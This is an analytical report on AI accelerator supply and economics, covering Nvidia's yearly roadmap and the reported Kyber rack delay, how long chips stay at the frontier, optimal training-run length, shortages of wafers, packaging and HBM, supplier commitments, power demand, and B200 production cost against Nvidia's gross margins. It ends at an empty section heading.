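### The yearly rhythm and what comes next

In May 2024 Huang told investors that Nvidia was on a "one-year rhythm." Before that, Nvidia had released a new data-centre architecture about every two years, though three years separated Volta and Ampere. The roadmap now has a product for every year: Blackwell in 2024, the B300 in 2025, Rubin in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the dates for Rubin Ultra and Feynman still stood after Nvidia's November 2026 earnings call.

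New architectures, such as Hopper, Blackwell, Rubin and Feynman, still arrive only every two years, with refreshes in the years between. Refreshes vary widely in how much they add, and the B300 added almost nothing at 16-bit precision, so yearly releases do not guarantee a yearly jump in training speed.

Nvidia originally planned for each Rubin Ultra package to have four large dies instead of two, and for a new rack called Kyber to hold 144 packages, twice as many as the Oberon rack. Nvidia described Kyber as housing 576 GPUs by 2027, which matches 144 packages if Nvidia counted each die as a GPU.

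In July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra had been delayed by more than 12 months, to 2028. The delay stems from a circuit board that replaces the cables between the accelerators and the switches, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026). Trade analyses describe the board as having 78 layers and an area of nearly a square metre, with gaps of 25 micrometres or less between its copper lines. Signals weaken as the number of layers grows. A version without the board would need more than 20,000 cables. SemiAnalysis also reported that Nvidia had cancelled a stopgap, two Oberon racks bolted back to back, after its largest customers objected.

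Nvidia told Tom's Hardware, "Our roadmap is intact," but gave no details. The company denied the rumoured Kyber delay, and suppliers in Taiwan expected little effect on its chip roadmap (Tu, 2026, *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*). A week later Huang promised "giant amounts" of Rubin machines but did not address the rumour (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). In its November results Nvidia again called the roadmap "on track."

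None of these phrases commits Nvidia to shipping Kyber in 2027. Rubin Ultra could come out that year in the existing Oberon rack, and then both Nvidia and SemiAnalysis would be right. A delay to the Kyber rack seems more likely than not, because SemiAnalysis named a part and a cause, while Nvidia's replies were general.

Tom's Hardware also reports that Nvidia has gone back from four dies per package to two for Rubin Ultra, which halves the computing power of each package. If so, the largest group of closely linked dies in 2027 would be 144 (72 packages of two), a quarter of the 576 Nvidia planned. That would make very large models harder to split efficiently. It would affect the total supply of compute far less, because a wafer yields the same number of dies however many go in each package.

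### The lull between generations

Computing power grows unevenly because new chip generations arrive at intervals. Suppose a chip maker ships the same number of chips every quarter and brings out a new generation, twice as fast as the last, every two years. In the long run, the computing power it ships each quarter grows by 41% a year. Over any single year, though, it grows by 100% if a new generation comes out and not at all otherwise.

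The changeover can deepen the lull, because the foundry moves capacity to the new chip before its yield is good and assemblers have to learn a new system. Some buyers may also postpone orders to get the better chip. Epoch AI's figures fit this pattern, with performance per dollar nearly flat before the move to Blackwell and rising steeply during it.

In October 2026 Epoch AI cautioned that slower growth may reflect a lull of this kind. The timing fits, because Rubin had only just begun to ship. If a lull is the cause, growth should pick up during 2027 as Rubin replaces Blackwell. Continued slow growth after that would suggest a more lasting cause, such as a shortage of factory capacity.

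### How long chips stay at the frontier

Developers keep using a chip after its successor arrives. Epoch AI measured the time from each chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, defining frontier models as those among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. For five designs from the V100 onwards, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5 years. For seven older designs, the median was 2.6 years.

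Epoch AI left out any chip that had trained a frontier model in the previous seven months, since its time at the frontier might not be over. This rule removed two of the 14 designs in the data. The study therefore covers only chips that have already left the frontier, and its median will be too low if the newest chips last longer than their predecessors. Using publication dates tends to raise the median, because developers often release a model weeks or months after training ends.

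If an early large model appears about 14 months after a chip first ships, a lifespan of 3.9 years leaves developers a little under three years to train frontier models on it. If that lifespan starts at first production shipments, developers would stop using Blackwell for frontier training around the end of 2028 and Rubin in the second half of 2030. With a new product every year, developers will be using two or three at once for frontier training.

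Chips usually stay in use after they leave the frontier. According to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 call, the company described even its Ampere chips, then five years old, as fully utilised. But older chips' share of total computing power falls quickly, because newer chips are faster and more numerous. Epoch AI finds that new flagship chips account for most of the existing computing power within three years of release.

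### Whether to wait or start

Because chips keep improving, a developer who waits to buy them gets more computing power per dollar but has less time to use it. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) worked out the best compromise for a developer with a fixed budget and finish date.

Let compute per dollar grow at a continuous rate g, so that a purchase at time S buys e^(gS) times as much speed as a purchase at time zero. If the run has to end at time T, it lasts T − S, and its total compute is proportional to

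e^(gS) × (T − S)

Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives g(T − S) = 1, so the best run length is

T − S = 1/g

The formula comes from comparing what a developer gains and loses by waiting one more day to start training. Chips improve at a proportional rate g, but waiting leaves one less day for training. If the remaining time is longer than 1/g, the developer gains more from better chips than it loses in training time, so it should wait. If the remaining time is shorter, the developer should already have started.

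When compute per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, its growth rate g is ln 2 ÷ 2.5, or 0.277 a year, and the best run length is 3.6 years. Missing that length by a moderate amount loses little compute. A two-year run ending on the same date gets 87% of the maximum, but a one-year run gets 57%.

Real runs are much shorter than 3.6 years. Sevilla and colleagues attribute this to better algorithms and growing budgets, which also give developers a reason to start later. Better algorithms get the same result from less compute, but a run is largely committed to the methods it started with. A developer who waits can also buy more chips as budgets rise. If the algorithms' contribution grows at rate s and the budget at rate r, the best length falls to 1/(g + s + r). With their estimates of g = 0.28 for chips, s = 0.54 for algorithms and r = 1.03 for budgets, the best length is 0.54 years.

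| What improves while the developer waits | Best run length | With new chips added during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years | – |
| Chips and algorithms | 1.2 years | – |
| Chips and budgets | 9.1 months | 3.6 years |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 6.5 months | 10.2 months |

In the last column, the developer can buy more chips as money comes in and add them to a run already in progress. A rising budget is then no longer a reason to wait, because the later money can still go into the run. If algorithms also improve, starting early has a drawback again, because even the chips added later have to run the old algorithms.

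The model assumes smooth progress, but new chips arrive on particular dates, so a developer has to choose between buying the current chip and waiting for the next one. Suppose the next chip is six months away and gives 1.76 times as much compute per dollar, the gain from the H100 to the GB200. With a deadline in 12 months, waiting gives 1.76 × 6, or 10.6 months' worth of compute on the old chip, while starting at once gives 12. With a deadline in 18 months, waiting is better, because it gives 21.1 months' worth instead of 18. A delay like Blackwell's can reverse that result. If the new chip arrives three months late, waiting gives only 15.8 months' worth, 12% less than starting at once.

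Sevilla and colleagues expect uncertainty of this kind to favour shorter runs, because developers avoid tying up money in long projects. They also answer the objection that laboratories don't work to fixed deadlines. Many laboratories start runs at different times, they argue, so the largest model in any quarter will tend to come from the run that was closest to the best length. This answer is reasonable if the laboratories have similar budgets.

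Renting is a more serious problem for the model. A developer that rents a small share of a cloud's chips can wait until near the deadline and then rent many more for a short time. Sevilla and colleagues accept that their result doesn't apply here. It applies better to the largest runs, where a developer can't count on finding several times as many chips for a few weeks. Even a developer that rents may have to commit to a whole cluster for years at that scale.

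In 2025 Epoch AI updated the estimate, assuming that algorithms improve faster, by 3 times a year, and that compute per dollar grows 1.35 times a year. The best run length was then 8.6 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2. Epoch AI left out rising budgets, reasoning that developers can add chips during a run. But the 10.2-month figure in the table, which Sevilla and colleagues added in May 2026, shows that budgets still matter when algorithms improve. Repeating that calculation with the newer rates for chips and algorithms and the 2022 rate for budgets gives about 6.6 months.

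The training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. On that trend, Epoch AI expects it to reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, though its uncertainty interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029. With a limit of 6.6 months, the date would be about nine months earlier. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. When runs stop getting longer, developers will need more chips, or faster improvement in each chip, to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

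## How much computing power the factories can deliver

The world's supply of computing power grows when factories make more chips or better ones:

growth in computing power = growth in number of chips × growth in computing power per chip

Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the combined computing power of those shipments doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The average chip therefore had about 1.2 times as much computing power as in the previous quarter (2 ÷ 1.65), so most of the growth came from making more chips.

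The quarter's 800,000 TPUs averaged 2.5 H100-equivalents each. A TPU v7 counts as 2.3, so the shipments probably included some faster chips. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom began production shipments of a newer TPU, the 8i, during its fiscal third quarter. One company's shipments in a single quarter are a poor guide to long-run growth, because they can jump when a new product launches.

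### More chips or more silicon

Epoch AI's estimates for each chip and quarter allow the same calculation for all the large designers together. The table compares the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, with computing power in H100-equivalents. The Nvidia rows leave out the H20, a much weakened Hopper chip that it made for China.

| | Q3 2024 | Q3 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All designers: chips | 2.25 million | 2.70 million | 1.2× |
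| All designers: computing power | 1.36 million | 3.89 million | 2.9× |
| All designers: computing power per chip | 0.60 | 1.44 | 2.4× |
| Nvidia: chips | 0.79 million | 1.01 million | 1.3× |
| Nvidia: processor dies | 0.79 million | 1.90 million | 2.4× |
| Nvidia: computing power | 0.79 million | 2.37 million | 3.0× |
| Nvidia: computing power per die | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.25× |

When counted in chips, this looks like the opposite of the TPU case, because the number of chips rose only 20% while computing power per chip more than doubled. Part of the change came from a different mix of chips, since Google and Amazon had stopped selling some of their smallest ones by 2025.

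Most of the rest comes from Blackwell's second die. Nvidia sold 1.3 times as many chips, but its foundry had to supply 2.4 times as many large dies, and each die was only 1.25 times as fast.

### How fast sales are growing

Chip makers rarely publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers for its sales database. The database's *Methodology* explains how it does this for Nvidia, which reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter. Epoch AI splits that revenue among chip models, using what Nvidia's executives say on earnings calls, and then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price. For example, if a chip sells for $37,000, $37 billion of revenue means a million chips.

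Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The total is within 3% of Huang's, but the model probably assigns too much revenue to Hopper or too high a price to Blackwell. Either mistake would make the model slightly understate the growth in computing power during 2025.

The other estimates are less certain. Epoch AI bases its Google estimate on Broadcom's revenue and a model of TPU production costs. It relies on outside analysts for Huawei and is least confident about its Amazon estimate. In most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals, the upper end is about twice the lower end. Growth rates are more certain than totals because an error that stays the same from quarter to quarter cancels out.

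Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when the H100 arrived and demand surged after the release of ChatGPT.

In January 2026 Epoch AI had published a higher figure, 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The two figures are compatible because the January one comes from fitting a single exponential curve to all the quarters, which averages the surge with the slower growth afterwards. One year of sixfold growth and two years of 2.5-fold growth multiply sales by 37.5, equivalent to growing about 3.3 times a year for three years. The 2.5 figure is the better estimate of how fast supply is growing now.

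The January figure may also be slightly too high. Data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin only in 2024, so their first appearance in the data looks like growth. Epoch AI considers the effect minimal, saying these companies made less than 10% of chips at the time. But in its table they account for about 25% of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2024. If they had held the same share in earlier years, the growth rate would be closer to 3 than to 3.3.

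A growth factor of 2.5 looks normal over a longer period. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's installed chips grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year from 2019. This total responds slowly to changes in new supply. The surge was still affecting the world's total in 2025, when it roughly tripled, according to Epoch AI.

Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The next growth figures will be hard to interpret because Rubin raises peak 8-bit performance, which is used to calculate its H100-equivalents, much more than peak 16-bit performance.

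If computing power per square millimetre keeps rising 33% a year, factories would have to make about 1.9 times as much AI silicon each year as the year before (2.5 ÷ 1.33) for total computing power to grow 2.5 times a year.

### Wafers, packaging and memory

Accelerator output depends on the supply of leading-edge wafers, advanced packaging and HBM. About 60 dies the size of the H100's fit on one wafer. In its component dataset, Epoch AI assumes that 50% to 85% of dies made with the newest processes work. At 70%, a wafer yields about 42 good dies, enough for 21 Blackwell packages with two dies each. Some packages fail during assembly, so a million finished Blackwell chips take roughly 50,000 wafers. That is a little over 1% of the roughly 3.8 million wafers made worldwide in 2025 with processes of 3 to 5 nanometres.

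In packaging, TSMC mounts the dies and the HBM on an interposer, a thin layer with wiring fine enough to carry data between them at high speed. The two dies and eight memory stacks of a B200 cover about 2,570 square millimetres. Interposers are also made on wafers, and a wafer has room for at most 27 of that size, fewer in practice because rectangles leave gaps at the round edge. An H100 needs a much smaller interposer, so Blackwell used more packaging capacity per chip.

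The HBM has to be ready before packaging starts, and if packaging fails, the manufacturer has to throw away both the memory and the dies. Newer chips also need more HBM. The B300 has more than three times as much as the H100 but only 2.5 times the computing power, so each H100-equivalent of computing power needs at least a third more memory than it did in 2023.

In the *Methodology* for its component dataset, Epoch AI assumes that a finished chip reaches its buyer about ten weeks after TSMC completes the wafer and eight weeks after packaging begins. The dataset estimates how much of each input four chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) use. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the amount of each input a chip needs, adds unsold stock, and compares the result with the world's supply.

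| Input | Growth in world supply, 2024 to 2025 | Share used by the four designers, 2025 | Nvidia's share, 2024 | Nvidia's share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers at 3–5 nm | 1.5× | about 10% | 5.4% | 7.4% |
| CoWoS packaging | nearly 2× | 87% | 53.4% | 58.5% |
| HBM, by value | nearly 2× | about 90% | 45.6% | 69.3% |

Any error in the sales estimates carries over to these shares. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the wafer share at about 12% and the packaging share above 90%. Other analysts arrive at similar numbers. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 packaging wafers in 2024, compared with Epoch AI's 187,000, and TrendForce put Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025 at 68%. These differences are small compared with the gap between the wafer share, at about 10%, and the other shares, at about 90%.

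### Which input ran short

HBM and CoWoS packaging have few uses outside AI, so AI chips would take most of the supply even in a glut. AI chips' high share therefore doesn't prove a shortage. Better evidence is whether suppliers are sold out and what buyers offer them.

By that test, packaging was the main limit from late 2024 to early 2025. The four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, and TSMC's chief executive said repeatedly that this capacity was sold out through 2025 and into 2026. The component data don't cover 2023, when H100s were scarce. Packaging was probably a limit then too, because TSMC could package only 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of that year, compared with 35,000 to 40,000 a year later.

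Packaging constraints eased in the second quarter of 2025. The four designers' share fell to 83% and stayed near that level, partly because new capacity had exceeded demand in some lines. TSMC sells several kinds of CoWoS. In mid-2025 it had spare capacity for the kind that most AI chips use, but capacity for the newer kind, which Blackwell needs, remained tight.

Memory then became the limit. The four designers' share of HBM rose from about two thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025, when SK Hynix and Micron had sold their output for the year. Annual shares are more reliable than quarterly ones, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, but buyers' behaviour also suggests that memory was the limit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) mentions reports that large customers offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even for their lithography machines.

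Export controls hid some of the shortage at first. Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before American restrictions took effect in December 2024, and SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China that month. In the following quarter the global HBM market shrank from $7.5 billion to $6.5 billion, but the amount going to the four American designers rose by about 15%. They got more memory because Chinese buyers got less, a shift that can't be repeated.

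Memory was still scarce in 2026, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. The shortage has raised memory's share of a chip's production cost.

Wafers have been easier to get. TSMC's leading-edge factories were busy in 2024 and 2025, but AI chip designers used a tenth of their output, so they could get more by outbidding the makers of phones and PCs. Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than the four designers together.

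That will be harder with Rubin, which moves Nvidia's main product to 3 nanometres. Factories worldwide made only about 1.4 million 3-nanometre wafers in 2025. If all the wafers the four designers used that year had been 3-nanometre ones, the designers would have taken 27% of the supply instead of 10%. Doubling their wafer use would take them past half. They could then no longer get enough wafers just by outbidding other customers, and TSMC would have to build more capacity.

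### How long new capacity takes

Packaging capacity can grow quickly. By the middle of analysts' estimates, CoWoS capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 during 2024 and 1.9 during 2025. Projections of 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 imply growth by a factor of only 1.4 during that year. The supply reaching customers would grow more than that, since average capacity over 2026 would be about 1.6 times the 2025 average. That is still less than the factor of 1.9 needed to keep computing power on its long-run trend, so better chips or other packaging companies would have to make up the difference. Nvidia has signed agreements with two such companies, SPIL and Amkor.

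A factory for leading-edge wafers takes much longer to build. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told investors in January 2026 that it takes two to three years, so money spent that year would add little supply before 2028. TSMC can sometimes get more wafers sooner by raising existing plants' productivity or converting lines from older processes.

Memory falls somewhere in between. Makers can switch some production lines from ordinary memory to HBM, which leaves less memory for phones and computers, but to expand further they need new factories too. Epoch AI expects a shortage that was already severe in late 2025 to last through 2027, which implies a wait of at least two years.

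### Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers

Nvidia has responded by ordering further ahead. Its supply and capacity commitments, which are contracts for future components and factory output, rose from $119 billion at the end of April 2026 to $279 billion at the end of July and $390 billion at the end of October. Nvidia attributed most of the latest rise to multi-year memory contracts, according to Tom's Hardware.

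The contracts run as follows:

| Nvidia's fiscal year | Roughly | Commitments due |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 | November 2026 to January 2027 | $69 billion |
| 2028 | February 2027 to January 2028 | $203 billion |
| 2029 | February 2028 to January 2029 | $92 billion |
| 2030 and later | from February 2029 | $26 billion |

These are very large sums for component purchases. The four designers together spent $52 billion on chip components in all of 2025. Nvidia's products cost it about $29 billion to make in the quarter to October 2026, and its commitments for fiscal 2028 average $51 billion a quarter, or 1.7 times as much. That won't necessarily buy 1.7 times as many chips, because memory and other components have become more expensive.

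Such contracts can expand supply or only reserve it, depending largely on when they fall due. Nobody can build a memory factory in time for deliveries in January 2027, so the first $69 billion buys output from plants that already exist. Much of the $203 billion must also go to existing plants or to plants already under construction. If Nvidia had not signed, other buyers would have taken most of that output. The $118 billion due from February 2028 could expand supply, because a supplier that signs in 2026 still has time to build. A guaranteed buyer makes building less risky, and Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, has said that the company may also pay suppliers in advance or help them expand in other ways.

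The other three American designers did not lose share of the HBM market when Nvidia's share rose from 46% in 2024 to 69% in 2025. AMD, Google and Amazon together had about 20% in 2024 and about 21% in 2025, and their purchases nearly doubled along with the market. The share of all other buyers fell from about a third to a tenth, largely because of the export controls on China. Nvidia's gain is therefore weak support for the view that the contracts are used against rivals.

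But the 2026 commitments are far larger and the shortage has lasted longer, so Nvidia's rivals may do worse this time. Most likely, the contracts will mainly determine who gets the chips until early 2028 and add to supply after that. How much they add depends on whether suppliers would have built the same factories anyway.

Nvidia has raised its expected revenue growth for fiscal 2028 from about 70% to 75%, partly because it expects to secure more manufacturing capacity. If performance per dollar continues to improve by 40% to 50% a year, 75% more revenue means about 2.5 times as much computing power as the year before, which matches the recent trend. The price increases Nvidia plans for that year would lower this figure.

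### Why chip profits don't become factories

Chip makers' profits could in principle pay for a much faster expansion of the factories. Nvidia made a profit of $65.3 billion in the quarter to October 2026, slightly more than TSMC's revenue from 3- and 5-nanometre wafers in all of 2025. TSMC reported capital spending of about $36 billion in 2022, $30 billion in each of 2023 and 2024, and $41 billion in 2025, a total of $137 billion. At that quarter's rate, Nvidia would make $261 billion in profit in a year, nearly twice what TSMC spent over those four years.

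According to this argument, supply grows too slowly because the profit goes mainly to Nvidia rather than to the companies that build the factories. A small part of Nvidia's profit would pay for many more factories, and Nvidia could sell everything they made.

But TSMC, which would have to build the factories, earns much less from each chip than Nvidia does. In 2025 the four designers spent about $15 billion on wafers and packaging, nearly all of it at TSMC. Nvidia alone took in $111 billion from AI computing in the first nine months of its fiscal year. If TSMC builds a factory and AI demand holds up, most of the extra profit goes to Nvidia. If demand collapses, Nvidia can order less, but TSMC is left with a plant it planned to use for many years.

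TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in January 2026 that he was nervous about whether AI demand would last, and that careless investment would be a disaster for the company. TSMC still planned to invest more than $50 billion that year.

A collapse in AI orders would hurt some suppliers more than others. A 3-nanometre factory can make phone processors instead, although phone makers might pay less for the wafers. Packaging lines have fewer other customers. Memory makers could go back to ordinary memory, but its price would fall if all that capacity returned suddenly.

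Advance payments and multi-year contracts are the obvious remedy, because they move part of the risk to the companies that earn most of the profit. The offers to finance SK Hynix suggest that buyers accept this reasoning. But even $390 billion of commitments can't shorten the two or three years it takes to build a factory. Money therefore limits supply only weakly in the long run, and it has almost no effect on supply over the next year, because the plants that will make those chips already exist.

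### Electric power

Electricity separately limits how many of the delivered chips data centres can run. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the chips sold up to then needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. By July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the demand at tens of gigawatts. The chips sold in the third quarter of 2025 alone had a combined rated power of about 2.1 gigawatts. A data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips, so that quarter's sales needed more than 4 gigawatts of new supply. If computing power grows 2.5 times a year and efficiency improves 40% a year, the power needed for each year's new chips grows about 1.8 times. That is close to the growth the factories need in silicon, so power could replace memory as the main limit if grid connections and generators fall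 behind. Chips would then pile up in warehouses, or buyers would delay orders. This does not seem to have happened across the industry by late 2026, since suppliers are sold out and a chip maker says demand exceeds supply, though individual sites may well have been waiting for electricity.

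## What a chip costs to make and what the gross margin measures

By most reports, a B200 sells for $30,000 to $40,000, about five to six times what Nvidia pays to have it made. The first four amounts in the table come from Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, and the fifth is the remainder.

| Part | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HBM (192 GB) | $2,900 | 45% |
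| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Dies and memory lost when packaging fails | $1,000 | 16% |
| Two processor dies | $900 | 14% |
| Circuit board, power delivery, assembly and testing | about $500 | 8% |

The processor dies do all the arithmetic but cost less than a third as much as the memory. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC charges $17,000 for a wafer made with the 4NP process. About 60 dies of this size fit on a wafer, and if 60% of them work, each of the 36 good dies costs about $470. The two in each chip therefore cost about $940, close to Epoch AI's figure. The chip's 192 gigabytes of memory cost $2,880 at $15 per gigabyte.

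TSMC doesn't publish its packaging prices, so Epoch AI estimates the cost per chip from TSMC's total revenue from advanced packaging. It assumes that 70% to 85% of this revenue comes from CoWoS and that Nvidia uses 63% to 70% of CoWoS capacity, then divides Nvidia's share by 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell chips. Because Blackwell packages are unusually large and complex, it also allows for Nvidia paying up to 30% more per packaging wafer than the average customer. The result can be roughly checked against Epoch AI's component data, which list a packaging wafer of the kind Blackwell needs at $17,000. At that price, the estimate of $1,100 per chip implies about 15 good packages per wafer, which is plausible because at most 27 could fit by area alone.

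If 80% of packages pass their tests, Nvidia pays for 1.25 sets of dies and memory for every working chip, which adds $950 to the $3,800 cost of one set. Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of failed packages is very uncertain, ranging from $420 to $1,700. Memory accounts for most of this loss, and including the discarded memory raises memory's share of the total cost from 45% to about 57%.

### How reliable the estimate is

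Epoch AI combined these uncertain inputs in a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation picks a random value for each input from a range Epoch AI considers plausible, adds up the cost of one chip, and repeats this many times. The results show which costs are likely and how far the true cost might be from the central estimate.

For die yield and the memory price, Epoch AI uses a triangular distribution, in which the likelihood peaks at one value and falls in a straight line to zero at both ends of the range. Die yield runs from 40% to 70% with a peak at 60%, so it can be up to 20 points below the peak but only 10 points above it. The simulation can't correct a wrong range, which is a particular risk for memory prices because each buyer negotiates its own contract.

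An accounting loss at Nvidia provides some outside evidence for Epoch AI's method of estimating chip costs. In April 2025 the US government restricted exports of the H20, a weakened Hopper chip made for China, and Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20 stock. Companies value unsold stock at what it cost to produce, so Epoch AI divided the $1.9 billion by its estimate of the H20's cost. The result was 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matches independent reports. This supports the general method, but the H20 has a single processor die and an older kind of packaging, so it provides little evidence about the losses in packaging Blackwell.

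The $6,400 covers only the finished module, not research and development, software, networking or the server. It is also based on a memory price from before the steep increases of 2026. If the price of HBM doubled and nothing else changed, a B200 would cost roughly $10,000 to make, about $3,700 more.

### From cost to price

A chip's price equals its production cost divided by (1 − gross margin), so the price is twice the cost at a 50% margin and four times the cost at 75%. The price rises increasingly fast as the margin approaches 100%.

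| Gross margin | Price as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 60% | 2.5 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 85% | 6.7 |

Adding five percentage points to the gross margin raises a chip's price more when the margin is already high. For a chip with a given cost, going from 50% to 55% raises the price by 11%, while going from 80% to 85% raises it by a third.

A fairly large mistake about the cost of a B200 has only a small effect on its estimated gross margin, because the cost is a small share of the price. At a price of $35,000, a B200 that costs $6,400 to make has a gross margin of 82%. If it cost $7,400 instead, the margin would be 79%.

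### Chip margin, company margin and net profit

Across the reported price range, the B200's margin is between 79% and 84%, which Epoch AI rounds to about 80%. The H100's was probably higher. Patel, Xie and Tseng (2024) put it above 85% in *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200*. Epoch AI's estimate that the H200 costs $3,480 to make is consistent with that figure. At that cost, a chip sold for the H100's 2023 price of $30,000 would have a margin of 88%, and the H100 probably cost less to make than the H200 because it has less memory.

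Nvidia's reported gross margin for the quarter to October 2026 was 74.8%, lower than its margin on accelerators alone. One reason is that the reported figure covers everything Nvidia sells, including graphics cards for video games, but this has little effect now that data centres bring in 93% of revenue. The larger reason is that Nvidia sells most of its accelerators as part of boards, trays and racks, whose other components probably have lower margins. Suppose a buyer pays $50,000 per accelerator for a rack, of which $35,000 is for the accelerator and $15,000 is for processors, switches and cables. If Nvidia's margin is 82% on the first part and 59% on the second, its margin on the rack is about 75%. Write-downs of stock that Nvidia can't sell also count as costs in the reported margin.

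Net profit is what remains after all the other costs. Out of every $100 of sales in the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia's results divide up as follows:

| | Per $100 of sales |
|---|---|
| Cost of the products sold | $25.20 |
| Gross profit | $74.80 |
| Research and other operating expenses | $7.90 |
| Operating income | $66.90 |
| Net profit, after tax and investment results | $56.40 |

Research and other overheads took only about a tenth of Nvidia's gross profit. Nvidia has to pay for research before it sells any chips of a new generation, so it needs some margin above production cost, but this spending explains little of why it charges four times that cost.

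Net profit can also change for reasons unrelated to chips. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* shows a net profit of $58.3 billion for the quarter to April 2026, which exceeded operating income of $53.5 billion because the company gained $15.9 billion on shares it held in other companies. Gross margin excludes such gains, so it is better for comparing the price of chips with their cost.

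### Nvidia's margin since fiscal 2022

Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2022 was roughly the calendar year 2021.

| Fiscal year | Reported gross margin | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64.9% | – |
| 2023 | 56.9% | Write-downs after demand for graphics cards fell |
| 2024 | 72.7% | H100 sales |
| 2025 | 75.0% | More data-centre sales, partly offset by the start of Blackwell |
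| 2026 | 71.1% | Blackwell's costs and the H20 write-down |
| 2027, first nine months | 74.9% | Mature Blackwell production |

In fiscal 2022 Nvidia still earned more revenue from graphics cards for games than from data centres. Demand for the cards collapsed the next year, and Nvidia had ordered more than it could sell. It wrote down about $2.2 billion of inventory and purchase commitments, which took roughly 7.5 percentage points off its gross margin. Without the write-down, the margin would have been almost the same as in fiscal 2022.

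Nvidia's gross margin rose 16 points in fiscal 2024 because of the H100. Data centres' share of revenue rose from 56% to 78% that year, and buyers competing for scarce chips paid many times what they cost to make.

The gross margin was 75.0% for fiscal 2025 as a whole, but it fell from 78.4% in the quarter to April 2024 to 73.0% in the quarter to January 2025, when Blackwell began to ship in volume. Blackwell's early packaging yields were low and its systems were more complicated. Its larger share of expensive memory also raised the cost of each chip.

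In the next quarter the margin dropped to 60.5%. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on the H20, covering unsold stock and components it had already agreed to buy. Without that charge, the margin would have been about 71%. The margin recovered to 72.4% and 73.4% in the following two quarters, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Results*. In September 2025 S&P Global reported that Nvidia expected a margin in the mid-seventies once Blackwell was in full production, and Nvidia had reached that level by early 2026.

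For fiscal 2026 as a whole, the H20 charge accounts for about two points of the four-point fall in gross margin, and Blackwell's higher costs account for most of the rest. Write-downs like those of fiscal 2023 and 2026 lower the reported margin without changing what a chip costs to make or what a buyer pays for it. Nvidia's 56.9% gross margin in fiscal 2023 implies that its chips sold for 2.3 times their cost, but about 2.8 times would be a better estimate for the products it sold that year.

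### Memory's growing share of the cost

In May 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spend on accelerator components. Memory's share of that spending rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. Over the same period, packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%, and the share for smaller parts such as power delivery fell from 15% to about 10%. Processor dies stayed at about 13% to 14%.

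These shares include memory lost in failed packages and memory the companies bought to keep in stock, so they aren't directly comparable with the 45% in the B200 breakdown.

Memory's share of the cost probably did rise, although the estimates are uncertain. If only the estimated cost of memory is wrong, the share was 48% to 56% at the start and 60% to 67% at the end. Epoch AI also calculated a more extreme case, with the cost of memory at one end of its range and every other cost at the opposite end. The ranges for the share then overlap, at 42% to 62% and 54% to 73%. But the share could have stayed flat only if the estimates of it were too low in 2024 and too high in 2025, which is unlikely because Epoch AI used the same method for both years.

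Spending on all chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for about $20 billion of that $30 billion increase, as newer chips carried more memory of a more expensive kind.

The data end before the worst of the price increases. In November 2025 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, told investors that input costs were rising but Nvidia was working to keep its gross margin in the mid-70s percent, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). By August 2026 Nvidia had dropped that goal for the coming year.

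### The fall to 71% and the new prices

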